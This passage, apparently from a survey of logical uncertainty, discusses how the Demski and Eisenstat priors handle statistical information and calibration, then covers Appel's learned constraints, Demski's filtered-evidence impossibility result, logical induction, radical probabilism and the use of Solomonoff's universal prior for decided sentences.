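A related objection to the Eisenstat prior comes from nostalgebraist. Mathematicians often consider a claim such as P = NP unlikely because so many ways it could have been true have failed. This reasoning assumes that the axioms fix their consequences in advance. Eisenstat's reasoner instead treats announcements as samples that only have to be consistent with earlier ones, which nostalgebraist finds hard to reconcile with any mathematical intuition.

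A more precise test of what the reasoner can learn came out of MIRI's December 2013 workshop, before Eisenstat's work. Paul Christiano noticed that the Demski prior handles statistical information badly, and Hahn's note gives this example. Let Q be a new predicate that does not appear in the axioms, and suppose a reasoner learns that Q(n) is true for exactly 90 per cent of the numbers from 1 to 10^100. Let c be the last hundred digits of the whole part of π × 7^7^7^7. Nothing connects c with Q, so Q(c) should have a probability of about 0.9, but the Demski prior gives it about 0.5.

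The reason is the order of the draws. The process effectively tosses a fair coin for each instance of Q it draws, until it has made 10^99 of them false, which takes about 2 × 10^99 tosses. The remaining 8 × 10^99 instances must then all be true. If the order were random, each instance would have a 0.9 chance of being true. But the process tends to draw instances with short descriptions first, and c has a short description despite its hundred digits. So the process almost always decides Q(c) by a fair coin toss.

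Suppose exactly nine of Q(1), …, Q(10) are true, and the weights fall so steeply that the process almost always settles them in order. The process then makes Q(1) false with probability 1/2, Q(2) with probability 1/4, Q(3) with probability 1/8, and so on, so the reasoner gives Q(1) probability 0.5, Q(2) 0.75, Q(3) 0.875 and Q(10) about 0.998. These ten probabilities average 0.9 because exactly nine instances are true. But if the false instance is equally likely to be any of the ten, each instance is true with probability 0.9, so the reasoner is underconfident about the instances with large weights and overconfident about those with small ones.

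A commenter objected that Hahn had used the wrong update. Without the statistical information, every combination of truth values for the instances is equally likely. Conditioning on the 90 per cent claim removes the combinations that violate it and leaves the others equally likely, so every instance gets 0.9. Hahn replied that the process may also draw the statistical claim itself. An example with three units and the sentence q, "exactly one of a, b and c is true", shows why this matters:

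| Procedure | P(a) | P(b) | P(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| settle a, b and c in that order, then condition on q | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| start with q on the list, then settle a, b and c in that order | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| settle a, q, b and c in that order, then condition on q | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The commenter is right about a process that draws only the instances, as in the top row. But in Hahn's example, the 90 per cent claim is short and most of the 10^100 instances are long, so the process usually draws the claim before nearly all the instances. Both updates then give a Q(c) of about 0.5, as the bottom row suggests.

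The failure also occurs with the Eisenstat prior. An announcement update puts the announced sentence on the list and continues drawing, as in the middle row, so it fails even where the direct update would succeed. If the announcer expresses the 90 per cent claim with quantifiers, the reasoner does even worse, because truth tables treat the whole claim as one unit. Every instance stays at 0.5 until further announcements connect the claim with the instances. Once the reasoner has received all those connections and all the theorems of PA, it has the Demski prior with the 90 per cent claim as an extra axiom, which gives Q(c) about 0.5. No contradictory cases remain at that point, so the truth-table check does not cause this failure.

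Demski doubted that the example was representative. A simple rule such as "Q(n) is true unless 10 divides n" also satisfies the 90 per cent claim, and his prior gives far more weight to such a rule than to any particular string of coin tosses. With enough observed values, theories that roughly match the frequency should come to dominate. Hahn answered that the observed values might follow no simple rule, and Demski agreed that the probabilities of instances with short descriptions could still end up closer to 0.5. Demski's defence is weaker for the Eisenstat prior, because truth tables cannot derive any value of Q from a rule that begins with "for all n".

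The workshop considered several repairs, but none was a finished proposal. Christiano suggested defining the prior as the coherent assignment that maximizes a quantity similar to entropy. Hahn thought it more promising to change the statistical claim to "an instance of Q drawn according to μ is true with probability 90 per cent". Instances with large weights would then count for more, so the process could not make half of them false without breaking the claim. However, sentences of arithmetic cannot refer to μ without new symbols and new coherence rules. A third idea was to draw groups of sentences at once, so that a compressed description of the pattern could come up before the individual instances.

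Another proposal is to draw all sentences with equal probability. This works only for a finite set of sentences, because infinitely many equal positive weights cannot add up to 1. It would also remove the preference for simple theories.

### The lack of measurements

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* lists calibration among the properties of a good reasoner. Garrabrant and colleagues trace the idea back at least to Pascal and prove that their logical inductors have a version of this property. No one appears to have published a measurement of how well calibrated the Demski and Eisenstat priors are on any collection of mathematical sentences.

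*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015) proposes a baseline test for methods that assign probabilities quickly, using sentences about the first digits of numbers too large to compute. Under Benford's law, which describes many sequences of such numbers, the first digit is 1 about 30.1 per cent of the time. The probabilities that a good method assigns to sentences of the form "the first digit of the nth number is 1" should therefore approach 0.301.

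In a simple case, the Eisenstat prior gives equal weight to the nine sentences that say a number's first digit is 1, 2 and so on up to 9, and to their negations. Each sentence starts with probability 0.5. After the announcement that exactly one of the nine is true, each has probability 1/9 by symmetry. If 30.1 per cent of the sentences about the digit 1 are true, the average log-loss on them is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and 1.07 bits at 1/9, compared with 0.88 bits at the correct frequency. The announcement therefore worsens the score on these sentences, even though it is a theorem. Hearing the first digits of a thousand other numbers would not help, because the reasoner doesn't learn frequencies. One could choose weights that give 0.301 from the start, but only by using that frequency to set them.

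The closest thing to a numerical experiment is nostalgebraist's program for chains of implications, which used direct updates. If ten sentences start at 0.5 and each implies the next, direct updates raise the last one to 10/11, or about 0.91. Announcement updates with equal weights raise it to about 0.82. Neither figure measures calibration, which would require comparing the probabilities with how often real sentences at the end of such chains are true.

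A measurement of calibration would also depend on the choice of sentences. If a test set contains the negation of every sentence in it, exactly half of the sentences that a reasoner rates at 0.5 are true, even if the reasoner has no information about which ones are true. A useful test would have to measure calibration on narrower classes, such as claims about first digits, and report log-loss as well.

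### Whether the cost is acceptable

In the 2018 discussion, one reader supposed that the weight on contradictory cases was acceptable because the aim was to make the prior untrollable, not to make it good. This is a fair defence of the result as a proof of possibility, because Eisenstat had to show that a computable Bayesian reasoner can avoid being trolled, and one example is enough to show this even if it is badly calibrated.

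Untrollability alone does not show that a prior's probabilities are good, because it is easy to achieve. A reasoner could give every sentence probability 1/2 until truth tables settle it from the announcements. Its beliefs would be computable and would change at most once, so nobody could troll it. They would also be incoherent, since it would give "A and B" and "A and not B" probability 1/2 each, which should make A certain, while giving A only 1/2. The Eisenstat prior is more interesting because it combines untrollability with propositional coherence, Bayesian updates and a fully coherent limit, but none of these properties makes its probabilities accurate before a proof arrives. Some of its errors are avoidable even though no computable prior can be fully coherent, since a computable reasoner need not ignore renamed variables or observed frequencies.

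*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* criticizes the consistency check as too strong, because full propositional consistency leaves no room for doubt about hard satisfiability problems. The standard example is 3SAT, which asks whether any combination of truth values satisfies a list of conditions, each of the form "at least one of these three is true", where each of the three is a unit or its negation. With 300 units there are about 2 × 10^90 combinations to check, and nobody knows a method that is fast on all such problems. People are uncertain about the hard ones, but a propositionally coherent prior must give the conjunction of the conditions probability 0 if no combination satisfies them all.

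For the Eisenstat prior, this is also a problem of computation. Before any announcements, a satisfiable sentence s has probability at least μ(s), while an unsatisfiable one has probability 0, so computing P(s) to within a third of μ(s) settles whether s is satisfiable. The reasoner must therefore know whatever truth tables can settle, however difficult, and may doubt the rest. For example, it must work out the consequences of a formula with 300 units but need not notice that "for all x, x = x" and "for all y, y = y" mean the same thing.

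*Further Progress* proposes a weaker check, which rejects a list that contains φ along with some sentences and a statement that those sentences together imply "not φ". The check takes little computation because it catches a contradiction only when the list already states the implication that exposes it. The reasoner could then remain unsure about a complicated formula until someone announced the relevant steps. *Further Progress* suggests that the weaker check would still lead to propositional coherence in the limit.

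According to a later note in the same post, this argument is flawed because the weaker check can get stuck. Suppose the list contains a, b, "a implies not φ" and "b implies not not φ". A truth-table check would already have rejected this list, but the weaker check allows it as long as neither φ nor "not φ" is on it. The weaker check must then reject φ because of a, and "not φ" because of b. The process that Slepnev and Christiano tried in 2013 got stuck in the same way, and a reasoner meant to learn such checks from experience has to take this possibility into account.

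## Other compromises: learned constraints, logical induction and the universal prior

The Eisenstat prior does not learn patterns, because truth tables are its only check and it always models announcements as draws from μ. In February 2018, a month after Demski posted the prior, Appel's *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* proposed an extension meant to learn patterns. The extension treats propositional consistency as one constraint among many, and the reasoner learns from the announcements which constraints hold.

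### Learned constraints

A constraint here is a program that reads a list of sentences and accepts or rejects it within a time limit that depends on the length of the list. The truth-table check is such a program if the limit is long enough. Trust in an outside machine can also be expressed as a constraint, using a program that rejects any list containing both "the machine outputs s" and "not s". This takes very little time to check.

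A reasoner using the modified Demski prior can learn to trust a program that prints theorems because the prior gives the program's entire infinite output a positive probability. Appel argues that the reasoner only needs to become more confident in the rest of the output when it verifies some of it, and a constraint can make this happen without assigning a probability to an infinite list.

One round of the process works as follows:

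1. Draw a program at random. Add it to the pool if it accepts the list so far, keeps to the time limit and is not on the blacklist.
2. Draw a sentence s from μ, which gives s and "not s" equal weight.
3. Run every program in the pool on the list with s added and on the list with "not s" added. Blacklist any program that runs out of time or rejects both.
4. Put the programs that accept only s in one team and those that accept only "not s" in another. Programs that accept both have no vote.
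5. Add s or "not s" to the list at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights of the two teams. Blacklist the losing team.

Suppose the list contains A and "A implies B", and the process draws B. The pool contains the truth-table check, with weight 0.004, and a second program, with weight 0.001, that rejects any list with three sentences in a row that don't start with "not". The truth-table check accepts only B, and the second program accepts only "not B". The process therefore adds B and blacklists the second program with probability 0.8, and adds "not B" and blacklists the truth-table check with probability 0.2. Some of the prior's weight goes to lists that violate propositional logic, so the prior gives up propositional coherence in exchange for the ability to learn.

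The time limit keeps the prior computable. Every round finishes in a known time and has a fixed chance of drawing s. As with the Eisenstat prior, a program can therefore calculate how many rounds it needs before the process has almost certainly settled s. By contrast, a program that prints an infinite list may still print s after a million sentences without it, and nobody can calculate how long to wait.

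Appel uses the weights of the teams to argue that the prior learns. A constraint that holds for all the announced theorems never loses a vote, so it keeps its weight. Any program that votes against it goes on the blacklist after one disagreement. The programs' total weight is at most 1, so a true constraint with weight 0.004 can face an opposing team of equal or greater weight at most 250 times. Deciding by a fair coin would not work, because there are always new programs that fit the past and disagree about the next sentence, and the process would get half of those sentences wrong forever.

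Appel's main claims are that a program can compute the probabilities to any accuracy in a known time, that Bayesian updates on sentences and constraints are possible, and that the reasoner eventually learns every true constraint that fits the time limit. Appel labels these claims "handwaving" and gives no proofs. One odd feature of the prior is that the reasoner expects later announcements to obey more constraints than earlier ones, because the pool keeps growing.

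The algorithm does limit what a troll can do. Let w be the weight of the program that rejects any list containing "not s" and accepts all others. This program stays off the blacklist until someone announces "not s". The next round draws it with probability w and then draws s with probability μ(s). The team for s then has a weight of at least w out of a total of at most 1, so the probability of s is at least μ(s) × w². The same argument for "not s" gives an upper bound. No announcements can push the probability of an open sentence past these bounds, but the bounds are extremely loose. With μ(s) = 2^−40 and w = 2^−60, the lower bound is 2^−160. The bounds also do not guarantee that the probabilities converge.

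Appel later noted that a reasoner becomes nearly certain that a rule it has always seen hold will one day stop holding if it learns a constraint that can get stuck, such as the weaker check Appel proposed in place of truth tables. When the reasoner runs the process forward, the constraint eventually rejects both a sentence and its negation in almost every run and is blacklisted.

One remedy is to let the process stop when this happens. The probabilities of s and "not s" then no longer add up to 1, and the reasoner has to rescale them. Appel wrote in a final note that the rescaled probabilities are still computable, although with very loose bounds, and promised a proof.

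### What a computable listener can believe about a speaker

Demski's *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020) contains a result that limits every extension of this kind. It concerns a listener who hears a series of claims from a speaker and updates by Bayes' rule on the fact that the speaker made each claim. Demski sketches a proof that the listener cannot have all of the following:

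- Computable beliefs.
- A rich set of hypotheses, meaning that any list of claims a program can produce has a positive probability of being what the speaker will say.
- Trust in the speaker. Given that the speaker claims X at time t, the listener gives X probability 1.
- Minimal consistency, which means that the probabilities of X and "not X" add up to at most 1.

Suppose the speaker is a simple program that lists the theorems of PA. A listener with a rich set of hypotheses gives this list a positive probability, and each correct claim rules out some alternatives. After finitely many claims, the listener is more than 90 per cent sure that the rest of the list will follow. If the program lists a theorem T at time t, the listener is more than 90 per cent sure of hearing T at that time and trusts the speaker, so T must have probability above 0.9. By minimal consistency, every refutable sentence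 has probability below 0.1. A program could then use the listener's beliefs to separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which is impossible.

A commenter objected that the listener might not know that T is a theorem, and so might give probability 0.99 to hearing "not T" instead. Demski replied that the listener is confident in a particular, easily computed list. Running the program up to time t shows what the speaker will say then, so a listener who is confident in the list cannot expect something else. The listener's difficulty is with T itself, because T's probability depends on whether the speaker will ever claim it, and no program can work that out for every sentence.

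The Eisenstat prior is computable, trusts the announcer and respects negation, so it cannot include the rich hypotheses. It gives probability zero to the hypothesis of a speaker who lists exactly the theorems of PA. Demski later wrote that the argument would be better presented as a negative result about adding richer learning to Eisenstat's prior. The result does not show that all of that prior's failures are unavoidable, since it rules out confidence in a complete list of theorems but not learning that renaming variables makes no difference.

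Appel had encountered a related tension between predicting sequences and judging what is true. A reasoner that predicts announcements well should sometimes believe that neither s nor "not s" will appear for an astronomically long time. But the prior is computable because one of the two almost certainly appears by a known time.

Another comment suggests giving up complete hypotheses. In its example, Alice has to answer questions, and Carol teaches her the answers one at a time. Alice could use the simple idea that Carol's answers are correct without having a probability for every question. She would then correctly answer anything Carol has taught her or will teach her within the next thousand steps. Demski liked the example because a computationally limited Bayesian cannot represent this idea as a complete hypothesis.

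*The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news* replies to Demski with an everyday case. Two camps of news sources each try to persuade a reader who doesn't know how reliable any source is. Whichever camp succeeds will make its own sources look believable and the other camp's look unreliable. Both camps also include reliable sources that report selected facts accurately. The case shows how hard selected evidence can be to interpret, but it illustrates a weaker point than Demski's theorem. With finitely many sources and claims, a program can calculate the Bayesian answer, even if the calculation takes too long to be useful.

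### Logical induction

Logical induction is computable, but it gives up Bayesian updates on proofs and coherence at every finite stage. Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. On day n, the reasoner posts a price Pₙ(s) for each sentence s and has to buy or sell shares in s at that price. Each share pays a dollar if s is true. Meanwhile, a deductive process, such as a theorem prover, publishes a growing finite list of theorems.

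A trader is a program that decides each day what to buy and sell. It must compute its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n, and its orders must vary continuously with the prices. Without continuity, there might be no acceptable price for a sentence such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents", because a trader who bought it whenever the price was below 50 cents and sold it otherwise would profit at every price. A continuous strategy that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between.

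Each day, we value a trader's holdings under every assignment of truth values that is consistent, by truth tables alone, with the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

A trader can profit even from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the deductive process publishes "A or B", at least one of the two sentences is true in every remaining combination of truth values, so the shares are worth at least $10. A market that kept offering these prices would be exploitable.

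Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. In the discussion of Yuan's essay, Oscar Cunningham explains the construction using a single "super-bookie" that combines all the polynomial-time traders, so it could exploit the prices if any of them could. Because its strategy is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are prices at which it makes no trades. The algorithm finds close enough approximations to such prices and posts them.

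### What a logical inductor learns

The price of every sentence converges. If it did not, it would pass between two levels forever, say below 40 cents and above 60 cents. A trader could buy one share whenever the price fell below 40 cents and sell it once the price rose above 60 cents. Each round trip would earn at least 20 cents, whether or not the sentence is true, and the trader would never own more than one share. If the price failed to rise again, the trader would lose at most 40 cents. Endless swings would therefore give unlimited profit at limited risk. (The actual proof uses a trader that buys and sells gradually near the two levels, to satisfy the continuity condition.)

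A logical inductor's prices converge for every computable deductive process, so a troll cannot keep them oscillating forever. This is true even if the troll looks at yesterday's prices before choosing today's theorem, because the troll and the market together still form a program. The trolling theorem does not apply because the prices are not propositionally coherent and the inductor does not update them by conditioning on theorems.

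Other theorems follow from similar trading arguments, each with its own conditions:

- **Coherence in the limit.** If the deductive process eventually rules out exactly the combinations that PA excludes, the limiting prices form a fully coherent prior. For example, if the price of a published theorem stayed at 90 cents, a trader could buy a share every day and gain 10 cents each time.
- **Learning patterns of theorems.** If a polynomial-time program lists theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, then Pₙ(φₙ) goes to 1, however long the proofs are.
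- **Calibration.** Take a list of sentences that a polynomial-time program produces and PA decides. Suppose the price of the nth sentence on day n is between 0.79 and 0.81 infinitely often. If the proportion of true sentences among these converges, its limit is in that range. If it doesn't converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to the range again and again.
- **Frequencies.** If no method with comparable computing time can predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" on day n goes to 10 cents.

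Inductive coherence already included a guarantee about patterns of theorems, but it lacks the guarantee about frequencies, as do the Demski and Eisenstat priors. As an example of the guarantee about theorems, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2 even though PA cannot prove this in general. For each n, PA can prove that the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2 by running the program, but this may take an enormous time. The nth claim itself can be written down quickly, and a logical inductor therefore learns to give it a high probability by day n, long before the calculation finishes.

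A logical inductor can also learn from analogies. In the same discussion of Yuan's essay, Benson-Tilsen considers two lists of hard sentences whose corresponding entries are usually both true or both false. The prices of corresponding entries approach each other, except where the market can predict that they differ. The mathematician Mike Shulman doubted that many of the analogies mathematicians use could be written as two such lists.

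The limiting probability that a logical inductor assigns to an undecidable sentence is never 0 or 1. In particular, its probability for "PA is consistent" does not converge to 1, so Sawin and Demski's result applies neither to logical inductors nor to the limit of the Eisenstat prior.

### What logical induction gives up

On any given day, the prices break the rules of probability. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm gives a non-zero price to only finitely many sentences at a time, so for most sentences s, both s and "not s" have price 0. Even among the sentences it prices, "A and B" may have a higher price than A until some trader has made enough money from the difference.

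The prices also aren't updates of a single prior. Each day the algorithm solves for new prices that balance all the traders' orders, and these need not be the result of conditioning an earlier distribution on any event. Conditioning a logical inductor on an extra axiom does give a logical inductor for the enlarged theory, so a reasoner can use Bayes' rule for new axioms, but it cannot account for everything it learns from proofs this way.

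No program can calculate how fast the prices converge, because their fully coherent limit would then be computable. The Eisenstat prior has the same weakness. The guarantee about day n doesn't solve this, because it holds only from some unknown day onwards.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing time inefficiently and doesn't select which questions to work on. Corfield considers the second limitation serious because mathematicians' reasons for believing or pursuing a particular conjecture are among the most interesting parts of the subject. Mike Shulman interpreted it more narrowly, to mean that one can't direct the algorithm to look for evidence about a chosen sentence.

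### The case against Bayesian updating

Demski argued in 2020 that giving up Bayesian updates is the right response to logical uncertainty. He drew on radical probabilism, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed from the 1950s onwards. Jeffrey denied that every rational change of belief comes from learning some proposition with certainty.

In the simplest alternative, the reasoner's probability for A changes to c without reaching 0 or 1, and every other probability changes to

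new P(B) = c × P(B given A) + (1 − c) × P(B given not A).

For example, a quick test might make someone 95 per cent sure of A, the sentence that a certain large number is prime. If B has probability 0.9 given A and 0.2 given "not A", B's new probability is 0.855 + 0.01 = 0.865. This rule is still rigid, meaning that it leaves the probabilities given A and given "not A" unchanged. Jeffrey also allowed updates that change them.

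The usual defence of Bayesian updates is that a bookmaker can take money from anyone who plans to update differently. Demski replies that this argument assumes the bookmaker knows in advance how the reasoner will update. If the reasoner knows this too, its updates should be Bayesian. But if the update depends on a long calculation that the reasoner hasn't done, the bookmaker wins only by knowing more than the reasoner, as in the bet on a digit of π.

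A reasoner still should not expect its probability for a sentence to rise or fall on average. Suppose it gives X probability 0.5 today but expects its probability next month to average 0.4. A bookmaker can sell it a share of X for 50 cents and pay it 40 cents for a ticket worth whatever price it puts on X next month. The bookmaker then uses the ticket's payout to buy back the share, and keeps 10 cents whatever the new price is.

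Demski also asks for convergence, which a Bayesian can fail to achieve even with an ordinary coin. Suppose a coin is fair, but a reasoner gives equal probability to just two hypotheses, that it lands heads one time in three and that it lands heads two times in three. Each toss doubles or halves the odds between the hypotheses, so with probability 1 the odds return to even infinitely often and never settle. A defender of Bayes can reply that the prior should have given some weight to a fair coin. Demski answers that a reasoner smaller than the world cannot include every possibility. This answer is hard to avoid in mathematics, since every computable prior gives the completions of PA no weight.

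In the comments, a reader asked how serious this failure is and whether it would persist if the coin's true chance of heads were 0.500001. It would not, because the small bias would eventually favor one hypothesis, though it would take about 250 billion tosses to outweigh chance variation. Demski said that his main concern was adversaries like the troll, and that in mathematics even an ordinary stream of evidence keeps moving probabilities up and down.

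The same reader raised a stronger objection, that a Bayesian can handle uncertain evidence by conditioning on something certain. If a neighbor calls to say that a burglar alarm went off, the homeowner can condition on the call and allow for the neighbor's unreliability. Demski accepted this for phone calls but not for logical induction, where new prices come from balancing all the traders' orders and several sets of prices may balance them. The reasoner would have to condition on the new prices, and it has no earlier probabilities from which to calculate what they imply. The reader agreed that logical induction is different and kept the objection only for the everyday examples.

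After this exchange, Demski's case no longer gives a reason to abandon Bayes' rule where a reasoner can say in advance how likely each piece of evidence is. Eisenstat's reasoner can do so for every announcement, and its probabilities converge. Demski conceded that conditioning on the order of announcements avoids the problem, but he suspects, though he has not proved, that all priors that avoid it will be either uncomputable or, like Eisenstat's, "really dumb".

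In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Yablo (2026) also argues for updates that are not rigid, in which someone may learn that E is true and at the same time change their mind about what makes it true. For example, a mathematician might learn that a proof contains an error and also come to suspect the second lemma more than the first. Bayesian conditioning on the existence of an error would leave the relative probabilities of the possible errors unchanged, but Yablo's rule can change them. It also allows two sentences that are true in exactly the same possible worlds to support different updates. This could matter for mathematics because every theorem is true in all possible worlds, so a rule that depends only on the possible worlds where a sentence is true cannot distinguish one theorem from another.

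### The universal prior for decided sentences

Another compromise returns to Solomonoff's prior M. In *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)*, cousin_it (2018) proposed searching for proofs in order of length and updating M on each result. The proposal codes sentences as bits in the way Demski had criticized in 2012. It does not require the probabilities of undecidable sentences to converge, because many such sentences "are basically hallucinations".

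Any sentence that PA decides ends up with the right probability, since the reasoner sets the bit once it finds the proof. The approach was attractive because M can learn computable patterns in a sequence. This led cousin_it to expect that M would learn regularities among theorems and predict them long before the proof search found their proofs.

Vanessa Kosoy replied that nobody had proved this. A 2011 paper by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane shows that a version of Solomonoff's method learns to predict bits that follow a computable rule, even if unpredictable bits lie between them. But logical relations connect sentences that are all still undecided. Suppose two future bits must be equal. According to Kosoy, the known results show only that M will predict the later bit after seeing the bits before it, not that it gives both bits the same probability in advance.

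In response, cousin_it retracted the claim and gave a counterexample to the general idea behind it. Suppose a prior gives probability 1/2 to each of two hypotheses. Under the first, all even-numbered bits are 0 and the odd-numbered bits are random. Under the second, all odd-numbered bits are 0 and the even-numbered bits are random. The reasoner then sees only zeros. The first bit lowers the probability of the first hypothesis from 1/2 to 1/3, the second bit returns it to 1/2, and the probability keeps alternating between these values forever. The reasoner therefore never learns that all even-numbered bits are 0, even though this is true and had prior probability 1/2. The discussion left open whether this can happen with M itself and a computable pattern.

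Garrabrant described a similar failure that can arise when a hypothesis in the prior predicts some bits very well and others badly. Suppose every even-numbered bit is 1 and the odd-numbered bits are uncomputable. One hypothesis predicts every odd-numbered bit correctly but occasionally gives the next even-numbered bit only a 10 per cent chance of being 1. Each such mistake divides its weight by ten. But four correct odd-numbered bits multiply its weight by sixteen relative to rivals that give each of those bits probability 1/2, so it can recover and mislead the reasoner again. In logical induction, a trader who bets only on the even-numbered bits can profit from these mistakes until the prices stop reflecting them. Garrabrant's objection applies to Bayesian methods when the truth has probability zero under the prior, as the completions of PA do under M.

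The proposal therefore does not protect against trolls before a proof is found. The trolling theorem does not apply to M, which is neither computable nor propositionally coherent, but no convergence theorem applies to this use of M either.

Wei Dai raised a more basic problem. A short program can search all proofs in PA up to length 10^100, print the answers it finds and toss coins for the rest. It would match every bit the reasoner ever sees, so M would come to put most of its weight on programs of this kind. Computing their predictions would require an impossibly long proof search, so they are of no use to anyone who wants a probability today. Demski makes a related point about scoring. A theorem prover that runs one step ahead of the announcements predicts each one perfectly just before it is made, but provides no sensible probabilities earlier.

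The suggested remedy was to replace M with the speed prior, which penalizes a program by its length in bits plus the logarithm of its running time. Searching all proofs of up to L bits takes roughly 2^L steps, so the penalty for Wei Dai's program would be around 10^100 bits. But Charlie Steiner pointed out that a prior that rewards speed too strongly favors a lookup table, which stores the known answers and predicts nothing new. A useful prior would have to favor programs between these extremes, and Steiner did not find a principled way to set the balance.
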